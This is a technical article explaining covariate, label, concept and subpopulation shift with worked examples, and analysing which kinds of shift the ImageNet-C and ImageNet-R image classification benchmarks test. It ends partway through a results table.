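# Which kinds of distribution shift image classification benchmarks test: ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and WILDS

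## Four kinds of distribution shift, with a worked example

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. A program that sorts photographs can do well on pictures that resemble its training pictures and badly on pictures from another camera, country or decade. Researchers measure this drop in performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled data for scoring models. Several of the best-known benchmarks for photographs build on a large collection called ImageNet. A low score on one of them shows that something about the new pictures reduces the model's accuracy, but not what kind of change is responsible. This matters because more varied training pictures help against some changes, while others call for new labels.

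The task in question is classification. A classifier takes an input $x$, here an image stored as an array of pixel values, and returns a label $y$ from a fixed list such as "cow" and "camel". Any source of labelled images has a joint distribution $p(x,y)$, the probability that a draw from the source yields image $x$ together with label $y$. Probability theory offers two ways to split it:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$$

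In the first version, $p(x)$ is the frequency of each image and $p(y|x)$ is the probability of each label given the image. In the second, $p(y)$ is the frequency of each class and $p(x|y)$ is the distribution of images within a class, for example what pictures of cows look like and how often they look that way. Both versions are always true, but the choice between them matters when the data change, because a change may alter one factor and leave the other unchanged.

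Distribution shift in the broad sense means only that $p(x,y)$ differs between training and test data, which is how Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define what they call dataset shift. Three narrower terms come from the factors:

- Covariate shift: $p(x)$ changes while $p(y|x)$ stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.)
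- Label shift: $p(y)$ changes while $p(x|y)$ stays the same.
- Concept shift: $p(y|x)$ changes, so that the same input should now get a different label or a different label probability. Concept drift is concept shift that happens over time.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The usual illustration of distribution shift goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed the tags that a recognition system gave to three pictures of cows. The tags for cows in a pasture included "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, while the tags for a beach scene included water, beach and seashore but not cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turned this into a thought experiment about cows and camels. In it, most pictures of cows come from green pastures and most pictures of camels from deserts, and a neural network trained on them fails on easy pictures of cows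 on sandy beaches.

Suppose 45% of the training pictures show a cow on grass, 5% a cow on sand, 5% a camel on grass and 45% a camel on sand, while in the test data each combination makes up 25%. Half the pictures in both sets show cows and half show grass, so only the pairing of animal and ground has changed. The probability of "cow" given grass is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 in the training data and 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 in the test data. A classifier that relied on the ground alone would be 90% accurate on the training data but only 50% accurate on the test data, the same as random guessing.

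Yet the probability of "cow" given the whole picture has not changed. A clear picture of a cow on a beach shows a cow in either set, but such pictures have become five times as common.

The kind of shift in this example depends on what counts as $x$. If $x$ is the whole picture, $p(x)$ has changed and $p(y|x)$ has not, so this is covariate shift. If $x$ is only the background, $p(x)$ is still half grass and half sand, but $p(y|x)$ has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, so this is concept shift. If $x$ is only the animal's outline, there is no shift, assuming that cows have the same outline on grass and on sand.

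A benchmark consists of whole images, so it is natural to take $x$ as the whole image when classifying its shift. But a trained network relies on the features it has learned, and relative to those features the same test set can be a concept shift. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues warn in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) against reading too much into an unchanged $p(y|x)$, because learning from a finite sample may favour simple functions that fit well where training inputs are common but badly where test inputs are common. A classifier that relies on the background can be such a function. In a simulated version of the cow problem in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), the numbers that encode the animal are a hundred times smaller than those that encode the background. A classifier that ignores the background then needs very large weights, so it is easier to reach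 a low training error by using the background.

The covariate reading also rests on an assumption about the pictures, namely that each one settles its own label. Take an animal so far from the camera that its outline could be either species. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, supply a formula that fits this case. They divide an image into core features $x_{core}$, which carry the class, and attributes $a$, which are other properties such as the background, and rewrite the label probability with Bayes' theorem:

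$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x_{core}|y)}{p(x_{core})} \cdot \frac{p(a|y,x_{core})}{p(a|x_{core})} \cdot p(y)$$

For the distant animal on grass, the first factor is 1, since the outline is equally likely for both species, and the last is 0.5. The middle factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in the training data and 0.5/0.5 = 1 in the test data, so the probability of "cow" given the whole picture falls from 0.9 to 0.5. For a clear picture, the middle factor is 1 in both sets, because the outline already determines the class and the label adds no information about the background. A set of mostly clear pictures with some ambiguous ones therefore contains both covariate shift and a little concept shift. Much of the theory rules this out by treating the label as a fixed function of the input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead lets the label follow a probability distribution, to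 allow for label noise and hidden common causes.

*Linear unit-tests* generates the four shares in the table from two numbers, in effect the share of cows, $s$, and the share of animals that stand on their usual ground, $p$. The training data above have $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, and lowering $p$ to 0.5 gives the four equal quarters. Lowering $s$ to 0.2 while keeping $p$ at 0.9 gives pure label shift. Cows become rarer, but nine cows in ten still stand on grass and nine camels in ten on sand, so $p(x|y)$ is unchanged.

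In pure concept shift, the pictures and their frequencies stay the same, but some of the correct labels change. Suppose the second label is renamed "other", which changes none of the numbers, and the cattle on the sand belong to a beef breed. If the user then narrows "cow" to dairy breeds, 5% of the pictures need a different label.

| Data | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand | Probability of label "cow" | Same, given grass | Same, given a clear picture of a cow on sand |
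|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Test: equal groups | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Test: fewer cows | 18% | 2% | 8% | 72% | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Test: "cow" redefined | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |

In the row with fewer cows, the probability of "cow" given a clear picture stays at 1 while the frequencies of the pictures change, so the pure label shift is also a covariate shift. Given the background alone, the probability of "cow" in the same row drops from 0.90 to 0.69. By Bayes' theorem, new class frequencies change $p(y|x)$ where classes overlap, so label shift then also causes a concept shift, which a user who knows the new frequencies can correct. The shift in the last row can't be detected from unlabelled pictures alone, because their distribution is the same as in the training data.

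Covariate shift and label shift can also happen one after the other. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) shows that after any such sequence, the ratio of test probability to training probability is a function of $x$ times a function of $y$. We can use this to check the equal-groups row, with the background as $x$. Dividing the product of the shares of the two usual combinations by the product of the shares of the two unusual ones gives 0.45 × 0.45 / (0.05 × 0.05) = 81 for the training data and 1 for the test data. Rescaling by a function of the background and a function of the animal can't change this figure, because every factor cancels. So no series of covariate and label shifts on backgrounds can turn the first row into the second.

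### Groups in new proportions

The fourth kind of shift starts from groups of data rather than from the factors of $p(x,y)$. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, attach to every data point a domain $d$, a source of data with its own distribution $P_d$, such as one hospital or one camera. Training and test data are then two mixtures of the same ingredients:

$$P^{train} = \sum_d q_d^{train} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{test} = \sum_d q_d^{test} P_d$$

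The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, but the weights differ. In domain generalization, the test domains have a training weight of zero, so the model is tested on, for example, a hospital or camera that contributed no training data. Subpopulation shift is usually evaluated by the error on the worst domain, and domain generalization by the average error. Koh and colleagues add that the distinction is not sharp, since a test domain may be present in training at a very low frequency.

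The cow data fit the formula if each of the four combinations is a domain. The training weights are then 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, and the test weights are 0.25 each, so this is a subpopulation shift. Testing on pictures of cows and camels on snow would make it domain generalization. The choice of domains matters as much as the choice of $x$ did. With only two domains, grass and sand, no change in weights turns the training data into the test data, because cows make up 90% of the grass pictures in training but 50% in the test set, so $P_d$ is no longer fixed.

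Subpopulation shift describes how the groups are mixed, and it says nothing yet about which factor of $p(x,y)$ moves. For that, write the label probability as an average over domains:

$$p(y|x) = \sum_d p(d|x)\,p_d(y|x), \qquad p(d|x) = \frac{q_d\,p_d(x)}{\sum_{d'} q_{d'}\,p_{d'}(x)}$$

If a given picture has the same label in every domain, changing the domain weights leaves the average unchanged and produces covariate shift. If each domain is a single class, new weights produce label shift. If the same picture can have different labels in different domains, new weights produce concept shift, even given the whole picture. Suppose two groups of users send in the same kinds of pictures, but only the first group counts beef cattle as cows. When the groups are equal in size, a picture of a beef cow is labeled "cow" with probability 0.5. If the first group shrinks to 20% of users, the probability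 falls to 0.2, even though both groups label pictures as before.

Amos Storkey described this idea before the benchmark existed, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009). He called it "mixture component shift", in which the data sources stay the same but their proportions change. Later authors have used the newer name, "subpopulation shift", more broadly. Yang and colleagues include attributes that have no training data. Their definition would cover the cows on snow, which Koh and colleagues would describe as domain generalization. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), a survey, likewise uses "subpopulation shift" for a benchmark whose training and test sets contain different subpopulations.

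### Does the image determine the label?

The two factorizations are mathematically equivalent, but which factor is likely to stay the same when the world changes depends on what causes what. Storkey's first example is predicting whether someone will have lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how common each habit is, but it gives no reason to think that a given habit has become more or less dangerous. So $p(x)$ changes, $p(y|x)$ does not, and the result is covariate shift. His example for the opposite causal direction is a spam filter that assumes the kind of message determines its words. If spam becomes more common, $p(y)$ changes and $p(x|y)$ stays the same.

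Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about the distribution of the causes, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. The probability of a cause given its effect depends on both, so it can shift when either changes. They call predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction, and their example is recognizing a handwritten digit, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. On this account, if people write fewer 7s, the 7s will look the same, but an ambiguous scrawl is less likely to be a 7.

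Moreno-Torres and colleagues build the causal direction into the definitions. Covariate shift can then occur only where the input determines the class, as in their example of credit card fraud, and label shift (their "prior probability shift") only where the class determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms. They define concept shift separately for each type of problem. In the fraud type, $p(y|x)$ changes and $p(x)$ stays the same; in the disease type, $p(x|y)$ changes and $p(y)$ stays the same. The second definition changes the category of the cows and camels example again. If the animal produces the picture, the change counts as concept shift, because the class frequencies have stayed at one half while the distribution of cow pictures has changed, even though no clear picture needs a new label.

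For photographs, causation can be argued to run either way between the image $x$ and the label $y$. The animal in front of the camera causes the pixels, but the label in a data set is usually what an annotator wrote down after looking at the picture. If someone found the picture by searching for "camel", the class came first, at least in determining which pictures were included. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls covariate shift the natural assumption where $x$ causes $y$, and its example is a classifier of cats and dogs trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. That fits if the label is a viewer's response to the picture, and much less well if it is a fact about an animal. Because no cartoons occur in training, the data also can't show whether $p(y|x)$ is the same for photographs and cartoons. *Invariant Risk Minimization* treats a meaningful causal graph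 over the observed variables as an awkward assumption when those variables are pixels.

So causal direction alone is a poor way to sort image benchmarks. But considering it shows why it's worth finding out how a benchmark's creators collected the images, who chose the labels, and what information those people had when choosing them.

### Rival uses of the same words

Researchers have long used the terms for distribution shift inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected earlier definitions of covariate shift and found several in which $p(y|x)$ stays fixed and one in which it changes. Storkey used "domain shift" to mean a change in measurement, such as in how a camera renders brightness, which is much narrower than what "domain" suggests to readers of *WILDS*.

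Current papers still define "label shift" in incompatible ways. Tasche and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) use the definition given above, in which $p(x|y)$ is fixed. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, define it as a change in $p(y)$ with $p(y|x)$ fixed. But if $p(y|x)$ is fixed, $p(y)$ can change only if $p(x)$ changes, so every case that meets their definition is also covariate shift. When images are judged by background alone, the test set with fewer cows is label shift under Tasche's definition but not under the one Taschin and colleagues use. Lecture slides from an MIT course use the term in a third way. Their example is a change in what "diabetes" means, which is concept shift under the definitions above.

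"Semantic shift" is used even less consistently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it for the appearance of classes that were absent from training, and treats label shift separately, as reweighting or mislabelling. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) also have unseen classes in mind, but their formula requires only a change in $p(y)$. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the term to cover both label shift and concept shift, and depict label shift as the arrival of a new class. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) puts concept and semantic shift under one heading. Adding goats to the test set, making cows rarer, or narrowing the meaning of "cow" would each count as semantic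 shift under at least one of these usages.

Part of the confusion comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, where the practical question is whether the model should answer at all. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of this field, divides distribution shift into covariate shift and "semantic (label) shift". *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two axes, the object's category and its other attributes, and compares the training and test distributions on each axis. Such a scheme can miss the shift in the cow data. Half the animals are cows and half the ground is grass both before and after the shift, so the distribution on each axis stays the same.

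From here on, covariate, label and concept shift have the meanings given in the list at the start, regardless of causal direction. The input $x$ is the whole image unless the text says otherwise. Subpopulation shift means that the same groups appear in different proportions. A domain with no training data falls under domain generalization, and a class absent from training is a new class. The term "semantic shift" appears only when describing work that uses it.

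### ImageNet and the five benchmarks

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web, and its most widely used part has more than a million training pictures in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet test pictures with computer-generated noise, blur, weather effects and other damage. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that paid workers took at home, following instructions about background, viewpoint and the object's rotation. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. WILDS, by Koh and colleagues, combines ten data sets, six of them image data sets, from applications such as tumour detection, wildlife monitoring and satellite mapping.

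## ImageNet-C: adding noise, blur and weather to labelled images

ImageNet-C is the easiest of the five benchmarks to analyse because it uses no new photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, used programs to corrupt the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and kept the original labels. The programs are public, so anyone can specify how they turn the original distribution into the new one.

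Hendrycks and Dietterich call each kind of damage a corruption. There are 15 types in four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in dim light; shot noise, which comes from light arriving in discrete particles; and impulse noise, such as bit errors cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

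Each of the 15 types has five levels of severity, so every picture appears in 75 damaged versions, 3.75 million in all. Where possible, the damage also varies within a level, so that no two pictures get the same cloud of fog, for example. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training networks on these 15 types but allow training on other distortions. They supply four extra types for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation).

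### The score and the first results

Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the share of pictures that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares this with the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

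A classifier can get a good mCE just by being more accurate on all pictures, damaged or not. The relative mCE therefore counts only the errors that the damage adds:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{clean}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^5 \left(E_{s,c}^{AlexNet} - E_{clean}^{AlexNet}\right)}$$

| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
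| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50, then a standard network, made far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but it lost slightly more accuracy to the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed between the two, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better accuracy in general. The larger and more densely connected networks in the lower rows did improve on both measures. These results are from 2019, and scores have improved a great deal since.

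The mCE gives every corruption type the same weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency. Those frequencies depend on the setting and are very different in a foggy harbour and a warehouse. Averaging over severities also hides differences. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compared classifiers at seven levels of contrast corruption and found that their ranking can change from one level to the next. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) adds that the same nominal severity may affect models differently.

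### Corruption as a random map

To find out which kind of shift this is, write a corruption as a random map $K(x'|x)$, the probability that the clean picture $x$ becomes the damaged picture $x'$. Probability theorists call such a map a Markov kernel, and Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, base a general theory of damaged data on it. ImageNet-C draws a labelled picture $(x,y)$ from the old distribution $p$, replaces $x$ with a draw from $K$, and leaves $y$ alone. The new joint distribution is

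$$\tilde p(x',y) = \sum_x p(x,y)\,K(x'|x)$$

Three facts follow.

1. Summing over $x'$ gives $\tilde p(y) = p(y)$, because the probabilities in $K$ add up to 1 for each clean picture. The class frequencies are fixed.
2. Dividing by $p(y)$ gives $\tilde p(x'|y) = \sum_x p(x|y)\,K(x'|x)$. Pictures within a class look different from before, so this is not label shift.
3. Dividing by $\tilde p(x')$ gives the new label probability:

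$$\tilde p(y|x') = \sum_x p(y|x)\,r(x|x'), \qquad r(x|x') = \frac{p(x)\,K(x'|x)}{\sum_{z} p(z)\,K(x'|z)}$$

Here $r(x|x')$ is the probability that the damaged picture $x'$ started out as $x$, so the new label probability is an average of the old ones over all the clean pictures that could have produced $x'$.

Covariate shift requires $\tilde p(y|x')$ to equal $p(y|x')$, the label probability of the same damaged picture in the training data. The derivation doesn't guarantee this, because each picture can keep its label while the label probability of a given array of pixels changes.

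The programs also apply every corruption to every picture, so the type of corruption carries no information about the class. Outside the benchmark, conditions such as weather are often related to the class. For example, snow in a photograph makes a ski more likely and a beach towel less likely.

### When blur removes the evidence

Suppose two species of fish look the same except that one has fine stripes, and that all photographs show the same pose. Only three pictures are then possible: a sharp striped fish, a sharp plain fish and a blurry fish. Blurring any of them produces the blurry picture.

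The training data consist of 10,000 photographs, 5,000 of each species. 500 of the photographs are blurry, and 450 of those show striped fish, because the striped species swims faster. So in the training data, the probability of "striped" given a blurry picture is 0.9.

Now take test photographs with the same mix and blur all of them. The clean versions were sharp and striped in 45.5% of cases, sharp and plain in 49.5%, and already blurry in 5%. The formula gives

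$$\tilde p(\text{striped}\,|\,\text{blurry}) = 0.455 \times 1 + 0.495 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.5$$

The label probability for the same picture has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, which is concept shift, even though no fish has a new label. If the blurry training photographs had shown both species equally often, the probability would have been 0.5 in both sets, and the change would be covariate shift. If there were no blurry photographs in training, the picture would lie outside the training distribution's support, the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. $p(y|x')$ would then be undefined for that picture in training, and the covariate shift condition would hold only because there would be nothing to compare.

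This change is distinct from the loss of accuracy. A classifier that has learned the training probabilities labels every blurry picture "striped" and is right half the time. Any other classifier would also be right half the time, because the blur has removed the only evidence. The concept shift here makes the confidence of 0.9 wrong. With 3,000 striped and 7,000 plain fish, and the same 500 blurry photographs, it would also reduce accuracy. The test probability of "striped" would be 0.3, so always answering "striped" would score 30%, while always answering "plain" would score 70%.

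Gaussian blur weakens fine detail without setting it exactly to zero, so in principle it can be reversed. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) describes a method that removes it perfectly in the limit of infinitely many samples. In a stored picture, however, rounding to whole grey levels can erase the weakened detail. For example, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every 4 pixels by $\exp(-2\pi^2 \cdot 3^2/4^2)$, or about 0.000015. Stripes that differed by 100 grey levels out of 255 then differ by 0.0015, and rounding removes that difference.

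Most papers call corruption covariate shift without discussing this. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) treats corrupted test data as having no semantic shift. In *LAION-C*, a newer set of harsher distortions, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) state that $p(y|x)$ stays the same. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) explicitly assumes that corruptions leave the true label unchanged, and only under that assumption does the problem reduce to covariate shift. The blurry fish breaks the assumption because it has no single true label. Iacovissi and colleagues list "attribute noise" separately from covariate shift. They use "attribute" to mean the whole input, so the term covers damaged inputs whose labels stay as they were, and it is a more accurate name for what the programs do.

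The usual view of this shift is still reasonable for mild corruptions, since a slightly noisy picture of a frog would be labelled a frog in any data set. It becomes doubtful when the damage hides the class and the training data contain similar damage. ImageNet's training images probably include little damage at the higher severities, while the web collections used to train many newer models contain plenty.

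### How much can people still see?

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging from negligible to pulverizing. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of images, leaves out level 5, the highest severity, because the damage often obscures the object. At that level, the image sometimes doesn't show enough to identify the correct class. $\tilde p(y|x')$ is then spread over several classes, and some of the errors counted in the mean corruption error (mCE) are unavoidable.

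Images too damaged to recognize can't account for most of the networks' errors, though. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 7,718 people on 14 corruption types, varying the damage continuously instead of in five steps. They found a larger gap between people and networks than existing benchmarks had suggested. When people recognize an object that a network misses, the image still contains enough information to identify it.

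People may fail to recognise a picture whose pixels still determine its class, so their errors don't prove that a distortion has removed that information. On the distortions of LAION-C, the best models now match or beat the best human observers. Human accuracy therefore gives a lower bound on how much information is left.

Whether the original label is still correct also depends on what the label is supposed to record. ImageNet-C keeps the original label on every corrupted image, so a photo of a frog is labelled a frog even when the frog is unrecognizable. That is right if the label records what was in front of the camera. If it records what a viewer would answer, the original label is wrong, or at least overconfident, and the corruption has caused concept shift even for a network that has never seen a corrupted image.

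### Re-estimating a network's averages

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) treats the corruptions as covariate shift and proposes a remedy involving batch normalization, a component of many image networks. Each layer of such a network produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers that respond to patterns such as edges or fur. Batch normalization subtracts each map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that later layers receive numbers on the same scale. The mean and standard deviation normally come from the training images. Fog or noise shifts the feature maps, so those values no longer match them.

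The remedy leaves the network's weights alone and needs no labels:

1. Collect $n$ test pictures with the same corruption at the same severity.
2. Run them through the network and compute the mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$ of each feature map.
3. Mix these with the training values $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$, giving the test values a weight of $w = n/(n+N)$:

$$\bar\mu = w\,\mu_t + (1-w)\,\mu_s, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = w\,\sigma_t^2 + (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2$$

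4. Normalize with the mixed values and classify the pictures as usual.

The number $N$ weights the training values as if they came from $N$ extra pictures. Setting $N=0$ discards them, and a very large $N$ gives the unadapted network.

Schneider and colleagues tried this on 25 ready-made networks, and the mCE typically fell by about 10 points. For ResNet-50 it fell from 76.7% to 62.2% with all 50,000 pictures of a given corruption and severity, to 65.0% with eight pictures, and to 71.4% with one. For a more robust ResNet-50, trained on pictures distorted with the DeepAugment and AugMix methods, it fell from 53.6% to 45.4%.

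The gain shows that some of the errors came from a shared shift in the features, which can be measured from unlabelled pictures, and that the corrupted pictures still contained usable evidence of the class. Schneider and colleagues suggest that differences in means and variances explain most of the loss, but this seems too strong given their own figures for the standard ResNet-50. Its accuracy falls from 76.1% on clean pictures to 39.2% on corrupted ones, and adaptation raises it to 50.7%, recovering 31% of the lost accuracy.

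A control experiment in the same paper suggests that the gain is the wrong test of whether the shift is covariate shift. Schneider and colleagues shuffled ImageNet-C so that each batch mixed corruption types and severities, and the gain almost disappeared.

| Test pictures, ResNet-50 | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption and severity at a time | 60.8% | 49.3% |
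| ImageNet-C, shuffled | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| ObjectNet | 78.2% | 76.0% |

If each of the 75 parts of ImageNet-C satisfies the covariate shift condition, so does any mixture of them, because averaging identical label probabilities gives the same probability. The first two rows therefore contain the same kind of shift, but only the first shows a real gain. The method detects whether the pictures in a batch are displaced in the same direction. It doesn't use labels, so it can't detect whether $p(y|x')$ has changed; a set could contain many blurry fish and still show a gain from its other pictures. The new averages also depend on which classes are in the batch, so the method can fail when pictures arrive sorted by class.

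The gain also depends on the network's training data. A ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet improved from 66.6% to 56.7% mCE. The same network, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, went from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger version got slightly worse.

### From synthetic damage to real weather and cameras

Real fog and lens blur are also random maps, but with a different $K$. The evidence is mixed on whether a good score on ImageNet-C carries over to them.

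The most favourable evidence comes from driving scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, to assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. They compared the models' scores on Cityscapes pictures altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at severity 3, with the same models' scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the average score on the synthetic corruptions correlated with the score on ACDC at 0.759.

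| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so the corruptions' names are a poor guide to the real conditions they stand for. Agnihotri and colleagues nevertheless call synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy on average, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which contains the same comparison, uses it to argue against the effort of photographing real conditions. That seems too strong, because the correlations are between raw scores, and a model that is better at street scenes will tend to do well on both sets. The correlations also don't show how far accuracy will fall in real fog.

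Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of cameras more directly in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lamps on and off, varying the sensor's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting 202,000 photographs form ImageNet-ES. Each photograph keeps the label of the original picture, so the derivation above still applies, with the camera in place of the program.

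The team then fine-tuned a ResNet-50, meaning that they continued its training, on several kinds of pictures:

| Added to the fine-tuning | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Accuracy on ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond cropping, resizing and flipping | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Digital distortions, including AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Camera photographs | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Both | 57.9% | 53.7% |

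Fine-tuning on digital distortions added 6.4 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the real photographs. Fine-tuning on camera photographs had roughly the opposite effect. A second comparison in the same paper suggests that distortions can help on real photographs. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment scored 61.4% on the manually controlled photographs, against 50.2% for a plain one. But the augmented model had also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the distortions may not explain the gain, and the fine-tuning experiment is the cleaner test.

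Batch normalization adaptation gives equally mixed results outside ImageNet-C. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, tried the method of Schneider and colleagues on photographs taken with automatic exposure. On ImageNet-ES, it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 39.2% to 34.2%. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, a newer set of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, it raised accuracy from 13.1% to 20.0%. The same network gets 80.4% on the original pictures.

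*Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes both camera sets as covariate shift, the usual label for ImageNet-C as well. Two test sets can therefore share a label, and even a formal construction, while a remedy that works on one does nothing or does harm on the other. The 2026 taxonomy of image degradations notes that object detection benchmarks are beginning to include real camera failures.

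## ImageNet-R and ObjectNet: new styles, backgrounds and viewpoints

ImageNet-C consists of existing photographs corrupted by software, while ImageNet-R and ObjectNet consist of new pictures that people collected to differ from ImageNet's in certain ways. ImageNet-R's pictures differ in style, and ObjectNet's differ in the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint.

The distribution of an attribute $a$ can shift between training and test data in two ways. The test data may contain a value that never occurs in training ($p(a) = 0$), such as embroidery. Or every value may occur in training, but a correlation between $a$ and the class $y$ disappears, as in the cows and camels example. In that case, $p(a|y)$ depends on $y$ in training but equals $p(a)$ in the test data.

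To see why the difference matters, try to turn the training data into the test data by giving each training picture a weight:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{p_{test}(a,y)}{p_{train}(a,y)}$$

A cow on sand gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5, and a cow on grass gets 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. With these weights, the training pictures form the same four equal groups as the test set. The training photographs include no embroidered cows, so weighting those would require division by zero. A network can recognize an embroidered cow only if what it learned from photographs happens to carry over. A removed correlation is therefore a subpopulation shift, while an unseen value, like the cows on snow, is a case of domain generalization.

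### Renditions of 200 classes

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built ImageNet-R from 30,000 renditions of objects in 200 ImageNet classes. They searched mainly Flickr, combining class names with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo", "toy" and "plush object". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk selected the images that showed the intended object. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed images that fit more than one class. The team also added line drawings from an earlier collection.

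ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, partly because art is easier to find for some objects than for others (there are more drawings of strawberries than of radiators), and partly to avoid asking annotators to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier.

ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." ImageNet-R therefore consists of what ImageNet was supposed to leave out, and networks trained on ImageNet did badly on it:

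| Network | Error on ImageNet, same 200 classes | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 62.8% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50 with style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
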